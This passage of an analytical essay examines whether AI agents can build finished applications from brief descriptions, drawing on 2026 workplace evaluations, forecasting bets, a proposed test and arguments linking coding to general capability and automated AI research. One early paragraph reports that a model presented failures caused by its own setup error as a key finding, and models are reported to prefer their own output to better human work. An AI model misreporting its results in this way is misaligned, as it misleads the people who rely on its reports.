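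In October 2026 Epoch repeated the idea on a larger scale, testing six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

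The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. For one graphic, they had many examples of Epoch's style, but Fable 5.1 put so much information into its chart that it was hard to follow, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text allowance too low, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that made the same mistake with the carers' app could take a broken sign-up page as proof that carers don't want the product.

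*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

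The models' reliance on first attempts and preference for their own output would be serious weaknesses in a product builder. An agent that settles for its first idea gains little from being able to build ten easily. If it also prefers its own work to something better, asking it to review the result won't help much, because the surplus features it added will look good to it. Review by another model or a person should help if the reviewer has better taste.

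This evidence about applications is indirect because the tasks come from a research organization. Epoch also sets the standard, so part of the gap may reflect one employer's preferences.

Mollick got similarly mixed results when he tried Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He asked the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales staff about local governments' planned parks and water projects before they went out to bid. To write the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments.

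Mollick would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of his MBA students. The model estimated that the business had a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the business before launch, partly because he worried that it would take people's money and give them too little in return. The test shows that the model can pick a plausible customer and problem, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have paid.

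The model did worse at leaving things out. When Mollick asked for an original research paper, it produced 182 pages, because it added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course in a fun and engaging way. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, the model made a children's game with bells to ring. In each case it fixed the problem within minutes once he had described it, but didn't identify the problem on its own. Mollick isn't sure how much of this is poor taste and how much is his own failure to specify what he wanted.

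### Whether judgement will catch up

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended ones. They have started to test agents on long, messy projects, including original AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading agents had written. A difference in feedback would explain such a gap, because models improve fastest where success can be checked automatically. The gap can therefore grow even if models get better at both kinds of task.

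There is also a good case that models can learn judgement from data. Designers develop taste by seeing many products and finding out how people react to them, and a model can study far more products, reviews and complaints than any designer. A company that sells an app builder also has usage data that nobody else has. If its customers make a thousand apps for carers, it can see which ones families still open after three months and use that data to train its next model.

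Some recent results support this view. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the leading Claude model's score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Willison found a game about raccoons dull, then within a few months found one about trees compelling.

These two positions are compatible, since the gap can grow even while open-ended work improves. Astra's results favour Kapoor and colleagues' position, because Astra has top benchmark scores but did no better than its predecessor on Epoch's tasks. Fable's results suggest that the weakness is not permanent. Judgement about familiar kinds of product will probably improve first, because so many examples exist. Progress should be slower for new kinds of product, because there is no data on how people will react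 to them. People often misjudge those too, so a model could match a human product team and still fail most of the time.

### Trying many versions instead

Cheap building might make it less necessary to judge what is worth building. On *Vibe Code Bench*, building an application with Fable 5.2 cost about $22. At that price, a builder could make 100 versions of the carers' app for $2,200, release them all and keep whichever one people use. Brooks would have partly agreed with this approach, since he recommended early prototypes.

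But the builder also has to pay to find out which version is best. In Andon Labs' test, Fable's five businesses together spent about $1,700 (their revenue plus their losses) and got about 650 clicks, so each visitor cost up to $2.60. At that rate, distinguishing a 4% sign-up rate from a 5% one would take about 13,500 visitors across the two versions and cost up to $35,000, while building the second version costs only $22. A builder with an existing audience would pay less for the test.

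Large differences are much cheaper to detect. If 1% of visitors sign up for one version and 10% for another, showing each version to about 100 visitors will usually reveal the difference, at a total cost of roughly $500. Trying many versions is therefore a good way to separate a hopeless product from a promising one, but choosing between two decent ones this way is expensive.

Small tests of many versions can also mislead. Suppose the 100 versions are all equally good, with a true sign-up rate of 4%, and each gets 100 visitors. The average version will have four sign-ups, but the luckiest will typically have nine or ten. The builder would keep that one and believe it was more than twice as good as the rest. A second test would correct the mistake but would need new visitors.

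Making applications easier to build doesn't give users more time to try them. If 10,000 carers can be reached and each will try two apps a year, there are 20,000 trials a year. That is enough to compare about 200 versions if they differ greatly in quality, or three if they are nearly as good as one another. If 100 builders have the same idea and share the carers equally, each gets 200 trials, enough to compare two versions of very different quality. This product is even harder to test because a family can share shifts only if everyone uses the same app. If four people have to join for each trial, the total falls from 20,000 trials to 5,000.

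In a crowded market, judgement therefore becomes more valuable as applications become cheaper to build. A builder with good judgement starts with better versions and tries the patience of fewer people with bad ones. Expert ratings and simulated users can't reliably identify the best version, but they can help the builder remove some of the worst before any carer sees them.

The argument for trying many versions is strongest when people build for themselves. Three siblings who want an app to help them look after their mother don't have to attract strangers or detect a difference of one percentage point. They can use a version for a week and, if they don't like it, ask for another for perhaps $20. But their mother's care has to go on while they experiment, and they are unlikely to put up with more than a few versions.

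## Forecasts of this capability and how they have fared

People were forecasting AI-built applications years before anyone could test them. Forecasts on this subject differ mostly in their resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Many of the forecasts are on Manifold, where people trade on questions with play money and the price serves as a probability.

### A story from 2021

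Edouard Harris made his forecast in a fictional story he published online in 2021. In it, Google announces a model that can generate simple SaaS (software as a service, or applications that customers rent and use over the internet) from a description in ordinary language. The public is astonished, hears nothing more for several months and concludes that the announcement was a publicity stunt. A year later, Google puts an improved version of the model into its search engine.

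The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether this was "just like Codex but better". Harris said it pretty much was, and that he was thinking of any business task involving a spreadsheet. Another reader objected that Codex could write only one function at a time, while a SaaS product also needs a database, a cloud setup and an interface, and compared the gap to the one between ten lines of code and all of Gmail. The objection was a good one, since many agents still got stuck on databases and setup in 2025.

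Harris deliberately left out dates, so nobody can judge his timing. The central event in his forecast has happened, though less dramatically than he described. Google's AI Studio and several competing tools make simple applications from a few sentences.

The first version of the story also had unemployment claims rising to levels last seen at the start of the Covid crisis. Kokotajlo estimated that, of more than 100 million jobs in the United States, between 500,000 and a million were in the kinds of programming, writing and video work that AI automated in the story. If all of them disappeared, unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point. Harris agreed and withdrew the claim.

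### Ten thousand lines without a bug

In 2022 Elon Musk predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet $100,000 against it, and other people raised the stake to $500,000. Musk didn't respond. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, list five tests and require an AI to pass three. One is to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a specification in natural language or from talking with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count.

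In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, reused this test as one of ten tasks in a bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be financially worthwhile. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. On a related question, they gave AI a 96% chance of passing more than two of Marcus's proposed tests before 2030.

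A panel of judges will decide the bet and can take months to do so. They have to consider whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks by September. Whether AI has solved the programming task depends on which of the task's conditions one considers.

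Size is no longer an obstacle, as the Bun and GitHub rewrites each ran to hundreds of thousands of lines. *The bitter lesson for robotics* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models have to rebuild a program by using it, without seeing its code. One of the programs has 61,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, and the organizations behind the test estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

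All these projects had an existing program to imitate, which Marcus's test doesn't provide. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this matters less than people claim. He points out that the rewritten program now runs reliably on millions of developers' machines, and argues that AI can keep refining complex software until it works if someone builds a way to verify it. That is a good answer to doubts about whether AI can produce reliable code on this scale, but someone with a one-sentence idea has no such means of verification.

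The test also accepts either a specification or a conversation, so a system could pass by working from 50 pages of detailed requirements. That would be little evidence that it could work from a one-sentence description. A Manifold question about whether a widely available AI model would be able, on December 31, 2025, to write a sophisticated 2,000-line program had the same problem. It originally allowed a 500-word prompt, but after doing a similar exercise, its creator decided that this was too short and raised the limit to 3,000 words.

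#### Conditions that people fail too

A programmer could make no more than one error in about 95,000 lines to have a 90% chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, assuming that errors are independent. Ordinary commercial software has far more errors than that. Testing also could not prove that a program had no bugs. If testers use it 3,000 times without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but a busy shop would reach 1,000 uses within days.

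"Reliably" does not specify a success rate. A system that succeeds nine times in ten is reliable enough for someone who wants a habit tracker and can try again, but a hospital would have good reason to refuse it.

The rule about libraries could even make applications worse. Professional programmers use ready-made code for logins, payments and dates because its bugs have mostly been found. The Calendly clones that did their own clock arithmetic, for example, offered times that didn't exist as a result.

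The creator of Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called the original condition silly and untestable, and instead required the AI's program to have no more bugs than a person's version of the same project. The AI may use libraries as much as programmers normally do, ask follow-up questions and run tests. It has to handle typical projects such as websites, but not highly secure code. The market's probability was 80% in July 2025, even though the question came from a test that Marcus had designed to be too hard for AI.

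A forecast that compares AI with people also needs to specify which people. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* asked whether AI could do the whole job of a programmer just out of university. Its creator resolved it as "no" in January 2026, explaining that it still wasn't useful to hand Claude Code a junior developer's work and only review the result. One trader objected that this differed from the written standard. Another had spent more than $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project he thought any junior developer worth hiring could do easily. The first trader replied that at most 80% of recent graduates working as software engineers would have managed it in 80 hours, and that even this figure was very generous. Nobody had given the project to any graduates, so the argument couldn't be settled.

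### Whole apps by the end of 2025

The forecast closest to building an application from a one-sentence description came from Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he gave a probability above 50% that neural networks would "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps (but not the most complex ones)" by the end of 2025. He expected most of the items on his list of predictions about nine months earlier, but allowed extra time because other people would apply different standards.

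Ngo's forecast was right by the loosest standard. In Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, a journalist describes having what he calls a mediocre idea for an app around New Year 2026 and using the app on his phone about half an hour later. But GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, passes only about a quarter of the tests on *Vibe Code Bench*, whose applications are mostly of middling difficulty. If "whole apps" also includes applications like these, the forecast was roughly a year early.

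Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* turned the prediction into a market with much more specific conditions:

- The AI writes at least 99% of the code. People may ask for changes in ordinary language, as often as they like.
- People may do up to 10% of the other work, such as deployment, plus anything the AI isn't permitted to do, such as registering legal ownership.
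- The app reaches some scale, for example 100,000 users, 10,000 users who pay $1 each or 1,000 who pay $10 each.
- An app that is bad but goes viral because an AI made it doesn't count, and neither does one that a single customer buys for $10,000.

The market price was 36% in December 2024 and had fallen to 29% by the start of November 2025. These prices reflect what traders expected, not what happened by the deadline.

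The condition about code was within reach by then, since Claude Code was writing all of its creator's contributions, about 40,000 lines in 30 days according to a post that Willison reproduced. The condition about scale was harder to meet, because even a serious app has to find users. It therefore doesn't follow that many apps would qualify if AI could make serious ones, as one of the traders had reasoned in also arguing that none would if it could make only toys. Even Moltbook, which became famous a few weeks after the deadline, had only about 17,000 people behind its agents. It might also have failed the last condition, since much of its appeal was that AI agents were using it.

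### Why the same systems pass one test and fail another

The forecasts ask for different degrees of "finished" and cover different ranges of software:

| Forecast | Degree of "finished" | Range | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's story | Works | Simple business tools | Has happened; he gave no date |
| Ngo, by the end of 2025 | Works, and is available to others | All but the most complex apps | True for simple apps, about a year early for middling ones |
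| Manifold on Ngo's prediction | Wanted by thousands of people | Any one app | Price of 29% two months before the deadline |
| Wadhwa and Marcus; Marcus and Brundage | Works, reliably and without a bug | Programs of more than 10,000 lines | Size reached, perfection not; judges rule on the bet after 2027 |
| Manifold's looser version, by the end of 2029 | Works as well as a person's program | Typical small and medium projects | Probably close, but needs a direct comparison with people |

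The same application can satisfy one forecast and fail another. If an agent built a hairdresser a 12,000-line booking tool that worked except for occasionally giving two customers the same slot, the tool would support Harris and Ngo. It would fail Marcus's test because of the bug, but might pass the looser test if a freelancer would have made the same mistake. It would also miss the Manifold threshold of 100,000 users, since the hairdresser would be its only user.

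The number of attempts matters as well. "Reliably" means that nearly every attempt must succeed, while the market on Ngo's prediction needed only one success anywhere. Suppose just one AI-built app in 10,000 ever becomes popular enough to qualify. Among 34,545 apps, the number of Lovable projects in Crissy Field's security scan, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9999^34,545 ≈ 0.97.

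A forecast with a very demanding threshold can come true just because people make a lot of apps, even if almost all of them fail. We would learn little from its success about what the next person who enters a one-sentence description will get.

Traders have noticed some of these ambiguities. One trader on Manifold's *AI will commonly be used to code simple apps* asked whether the question was about the capability or about many people finding it valuable enough to use, and suspected that most people would sooner search for an existing app. Operability gets the least attention. A rare exception is Manifold's question about when an AI will develop, maintain and evolve a full web application by itself, but only four people had traded on it, so its prices mean very little.

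### Forecasts of broader ability

Forecasts about AI's general abilities differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) answered 2047. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sees a 65% chance that AI will meet a lower bar before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). He defines "Minimal AGI" as a system that can do the mental tasks that people typically can.

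Much of the gap comes from the wording. The word "every" makes the date depend on the slowest occupation, and beating the top tenth of professionals is much harder than matching a typical person. Some of the gap must be real disagreement. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the most recent models came out. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers AGI already achieved, though he defined it differently, as an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

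A question about building applications is narrower than the institute's question and easier to check, though the hospital example could require expert knowledge of several occupations. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The applications with the most uncertain dates involve that kind of messy work.

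Forecasts have erred in both directions, so the record gives no simple rule for correcting them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a collection of forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI, although bold predictions are also more likely to attract notice. She marked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months as false in the relevant sense. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already looked too low by early March.

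### A criterion that would settle the question

A good criterion would test many one-sentence descriptions, set separate pass marks for easy and demanding products, and use a standard that competent people can meet. It might read as follows.

1. Three hundred people who want an application each describe it in one sentence of up to 30 words. They also write down five things it must do, which stay sealed until the judging. A hundred want something for themselves or their household, a hundred for a small business or club, and a hundred for an organization with more than 50 staff. The organizers collect the sentences after the AI system's release, so that its developer can't train on them.
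2. The system receives only the sentence. It may ask five questions in everyday language. Nobody else touches the code, and the user's help is limited to steps such as approving a payment or opening an account.
3. Each application may take a day and cost $200.
4. Three judges examine it: the person who asked for it, a professional tester and a security specialist. The two professionals don't know who or what built it.
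5. The application passes if it does all five things and its owner still wants to use it after 30 days, if the tester finds no fault in its core function, including when several people use it at once, if the specialist finds no serious security flaw, and if the system can make two changes the owner asks for without breaking anything. Hospitals and the like would run their trials on invented records.
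6. The system meets the criterion for one of the three groups if at least 87 of its 100 applications pass.

The pass mark of 87 is meant to show a true success rate above 80%. A system that succeeded exactly 80% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of reaching it, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would have about an 88% chance. The mark is demanding because the fifth rule has four parts. If they were independent, a system would need to satisfy each about 97% of the time.

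Professional developers should build 20 of the applications in each group from the same sentences, and the same judges should assess them. If most of the human-built versions fail too, the standard is too strict. These 60 versions would cost $240,000 at $4,000 each, the minimum price of the Upwork jobs in *SWE-Clar*. The 300 AI-built versions would cost less than $7,000 in total at Fable 5.2's average cost on *Vibe Code Bench*, though the judges' time would add a great deal.

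The criterion requires each owner to want the application, but not a market for it, which depends on advertising and competition as well as the builder. A stricter version would forbid questions, and scores would probably drop sharply for anything beyond a household tool.

Current systems might pass for household applications. They would probably fail for small businesses, because security flaws alone could cause more than the 13 failures allowed. Deng and colleagues' study found faulty access control in 64% of applications. Even if newer agents had cut that rate by three quarters, 16 applications in 100 would still have the flaw. Current systems would almost certainly fail for the large organizations.

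## Whether it would amount to general-purpose capability

A system that passed that test, for large organizations as well as for households, would have built hundreds of products for people in very different lines of work. It might then have general-purpose capability, the ability to do most intellectual work across fields at the level of a competent professional. There are two arguments that it would, one about what the builder has to know and one about what software can do.

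### The argument from knowledge

Rich and Waters used the argument from knowledge in 1992 to explain why nobody could build such a system:

1. To build a finished application from a brief description, a system has to fill in what the description leaves out.
2. To fill it in correctly, the system needs expert knowledge of the field that the application serves.
3. People want applications in every field.
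4. Therefore, a system that can handle any description has expert knowledge of every field.

They called this "superhuman" performance. Limiting the system to the later stages of the work wouldn't help either, because the people who test, document and modify a program also have to know the field.

Filling in the gaps is unavoidable, as the cash machine example showed, but the need for expert knowledge varies a lot. A hospital records system requires expert knowledge, unlike a habit tracker, so the argument for general-purpose capability works only if the AI can handle the demanding descriptions too.

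Even then, the conclusion is only about knowledge. Someone who writes software for a hospital must know that a prescription has a dose and a duration and that some drugs are dangerous together, but doesn't have to be able to examine a patient. Language models show a similar difference between knowing and doing. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It completes well under half of a set of paid freelance projects to a professional standard.

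### The argument from computation

The argument from computation doesn't depend on what the builder knows:

1. If a computer can do an intellectual task at all, there is a possible program that does it.
2. A system that can handle any product description can write that program.
3. Running the program gets the task done.
4. Therefore, the system can automate any intellectual task that a computer can do.
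5. Designing better AI is one of those tasks, so the system can also build successors that do whatever it can't do itself.

Premise 1 is true more or less by definition, but it doesn't help anyone find the program. A good program for translating Japanese into English was possible in principle in 1960, but nobody knew how to write it.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2, especially the word "any". Some programs also require much more than code. Modern translation software requires training a model on enormous amounts of text with expensive computers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If someone with a $200 budget asks an app builder for "a better version of yourself", the builder will fail however well it writes code.

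A shortcut can make premise 2 look true. An agent asked for a program that answers legal questions can make a page with a text box that sends each question to an existing language model. This takes a few minutes, and the program answers legal questions only as well as the model does. If we count this as building a lawyer, we learn something about the model's legal ability but very little about the agent's ability to build.

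### Three sentences

Both arguments depend on the system's range. Here are three sentences to try them on:

*An app that splits a restaurant bill and adds the tip.*

*A program that does the accounts for my small firm.*

*A program that does any office job.*

Building the tip calculator takes arithmetic and a little judgment. If four people split an $85 bill and add a 15% tip, each owes $24.4375. Rounding that to $24.44 collects one cent too much in total, which is too little to matter. Building many such calculators would not be evidence of general capability.

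The accounts are much harder. Suppose the firm is a bakery that buys an oven for $6,000 and expects to use it for ten years. Depending on the country and the firm's circumstances, it might deduct the whole price from this year's profit or spread it over several years, and the builder has to know which rule applies. The program also has to handle cases that no rule settles. If the baker photographs a receipt for a $300 coffee machine, the receipt may not show whether the machine is for the shop or for the baker's home. An ordinary program would ask the baker. A program that did the accounts alone would need some judgement, which today would come from a language model inside it.

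If the system succeeded with the accounts, that would show it could automate a useful part of one profession. This would be evidence of some breadth, since the task requires knowledge of both software and bookkeeping, but it would be little evidence of whether the system could also draft a contract or design a bridge.

A program that can do any office job must be able to write contracts, plan advertising campaigns and calm angry customers. Such a program would already have general-purpose capability, or something very close to it. The builder can deliver it only by calling a model that has this capability or by inventing one, so the one-sentence description presupposes that capability.

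If "any product sentence" includes the office-job program, a system that can handle all such sentences is general-purpose almost by definition, and we learn nothing about software. If the claim covers only most of the sentences people actually type, general-purpose capability no longer follows. For example, if 9,900 of 10,000 sentences asked for things like habit trackers, expense lists and small games, a system could handle 99% of the sentences and still fail every demanding one.

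A more useful claim would be that an AI can build finished applications from demanding one-sentence descriptions spread evenly over many occupations. Success would be strong evidence of general-purpose capability, provided the applications did professional work and didn't merely store records of it. Nobody has tested this, but we can still ask whether getting better at software tends to make a system better at everything else.

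### Companies that started with code

Some companies are pursuing general-purpose AI through coding. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Warner and Kant, who founded the coding-model company Poolside, call mastering software development the fastest path to artificial general intelligence. They argue that building large software systems takes planning, reasoning, weighing alternatives and some understanding of the world, which together represent much of human intelligence. Reflection AI makes a similar case in *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025). The company believes that solving autonomous coding will lead to superintelligence, by which it means an autonomous system that does most cognitive work on a computer.

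Poolside and Reflection AI both have a financial interest in the idea, because a coding tool is worth much more to investors if it is also the first stage of a system that does all office work. Poolside presented its version in *Announcing our $500 million fundraise to make progress towards AGI*, and the venture capital firm Lightspeed co-led a $130 million investment in Reflection AI in 2025.

The companies' plans are more cautious than their slogans. Poolside plans first to help developers write software, then to let anyone build software, and finally to extend these abilities to all other fields. Reflection AI planned to build a superintelligent coding system and then use it as a blueprint for other computer work. Both companies see building software for anyone as a step toward general-purpose capability, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are the same.

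Their main reason for starting with code is also a reason to expect slower progress elsewhere. Wang, Zinov and colleagues, in a later post also called *Poolside's journey to AGI*, describe software engineering as "a proxy for general intelligence" that suits training by trial and error. Code gives quick, automatic feedback, which most office work doesn't. Poolside's fundraising announcement predicts that software development will be the *first* economically important capability in which AI surpasses people, because other fields don't have enough data.

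Reflection AI soon found that a coding agent needs more than code. SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025) describes an agent that also reads a company's emails, chat messages and project notes to work out why the company's software does what it does. This partly supports the argument from knowledge, since building good software for a business involves understanding the business. But the agent got that understanding from reading about one particular company, not from its skill at programming. Lightspeed reports that Reflection AI has since turned to more general models, which cover reasoning and other agent work as well as coding.

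### Whether skill at coding carries over

The best test of the companies' view would be to train a model only on software and measure how much it improved at other work. Published comparisons of finished models are less informative, because developers train them on many things at once, but they show whether models that are better at software also tend to be better at other work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation as well as data analysis and games. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic publishes this score next to the results of other tests, including two of coding and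 one, AA-Briefcase, of general office work:

| Model | FrontierCode (coding) | FrontierSWE (coding) | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 41.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 20.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 17.9% | 61.5% |

The models rank in the same order on FrontierCode and on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so models that code better also seem to do better freelance work. But the gaps between them differ in size. Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 by 13 points on FrontierCode and by only 3 on the freelance projects, while Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by less than 4 points on FrontierCode and by 20 on the projects. GPT-6 Astra scores about ten points higher than Fable 5.1 in coding but well below it on office work.

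We shouldn't read too much into the 20-point jump, because a modest improvement in each part of the work could explain most of it. A freelance project counts only if the whole thing is good enough, so small improvements in its parts can raise the score a lot. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 86% of the time, independently, it completes about 22% of projects. Raising 86% to 91.5% brings this to 41%.

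All-or-nothing scoring also explains much of the gap between the 41.3% here and Fable 5.2's 93.8% on *Vibe Code Bench*, which averages over individual tests. By the rough estimate given earlier, a little over half of the applications Fable 5.2 builds there pass every test, which is still higher than 41.3% but much closer to it than 93.8% is.

An office-job program that just passed its work to Fable 5.2 would presumably do about as well on these projects as Fable 5.2 does, producing acceptable work in about two cases out of five. A person would still have to determine which results were acceptable.

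#### Coding agents in other jobs

People also use coding agents for work that isn't programming. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that, according to Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, Claude produces financial statements and gets the company's monthly financial review 90 to 95% done. This work is similar to the bakery's accounts, on a larger scale. But Anthropic has accountants to do the remaining 5 to 10%, and the coffee machine receipts may well be in that part. The baker would have to know enough to finish the work or notice what was wrong with it.

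*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. In a typical session, the user made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more the user knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. If coding ability brought expertise in every field, the user's expertise should matter less than it did in these sessions.

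There is a little direct evidence that skills carry over between tasks. In the *HiL-Bench* experiment, a model that learned to ask good questions on one kind of task also did better on another. Planning, checking results and recovering from errors are useful almost everywhere, so coding practice seems likely to help with other work, though how much is unknown.

#### A debate from 2023

Three forecasters argued about this in 2023 while discussing how soon AI could do 99% of the jobs that people can do entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, expected it within a few years. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected it to take much longer. He thought models might lose the thread of long tasks, fail to debug complex code that ran too slowly, and have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising.

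On the first two points, models have improved faster than he seems to have expected. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models in March 2024 could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. A year later they could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. The article also describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure setting. Models are still weak at choosing research directions.

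The software engineer Steve Newman suspected that debugging complex code might be "AGI-complete", meaning that only a generally capable system could do it well. Models now do a great deal of such debugging and still fail most of the freelance projects, so debugging evidently takes less general ability than he suspected. People once made similar claims about chess. The claim that building applications requires general capability could easily turn out to be wrong too, one kind of application at a time.

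Ajeya Cotra, the third participant, was surprised in the opposite direction. She had expected to have an assistant that could book flights and restaurants before AI could do coding tasks that take a person an hour, but the coding came first. Fable 5.2 now scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, so the gap may have been temporary. Still, for some time, AI's ability to code did not mean it could also book flights.

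Kokotajlo has since said that several stages of the scenario he sketched in the debate came true a few months late. Erdil conceded that reasoning had advanced faster than he had predicted and that AI had become more useful. But he thought progress on long, coherent, independent work was roughly what he had expected, and he wasn't willing to halve his timeline. Events since then support Kokotajlo on software but don't yet settle the argument about the other remote jobs.

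### The route through AI research

Coding might lead to general capability even if the skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. AI is made of software, so a system that can program well might take over AI research, and that research might then produce systems with the missing abilities. This is the last step of the argument from computation, and many forecasters take it seriously. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* singles out AI research because automating it could quickly bring much more capable systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in 2025, AI masters coding first and AI research afterwards.

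Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about how likely automation is to dramatically speed up AI research. It still recommends preparing for that possibility because the consequences could be extreme.

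Anthropic publishes more figures about this than most companies, and they differ enormously:

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Share of contributions to Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | September 2026 |
| Over 45 times | Daily amount of code per engineer, compared with 2024 | July to September 2026 |
| 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 |
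| Less than 2 times | Speed of research, compared with having no AI help | August 2026 |

The two figures about code come from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the first filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The amount of code is an even weaker guide to progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. One quarter later, the average was over 45 times. Even allowing for the difference between a typical engineer and an average, it would be unreasonable to conclude from this increase that the company's research had become five times as fast in one quarter.

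Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure by using its own models to rate work described in internal records such as Slack messages. The ratings follow a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and judged how far AI could automate each. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would also notice the problem, decide how to solve it and deploy the solution.

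Level 4 therefore closely resembles the one-sentence question, applied to research tasks instead of products. On that reading, the 26% figure measures range, meaning the share of one company's research that Claude can mostly do from a brief request. That share was below 1% in February, so the range is growing fast. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

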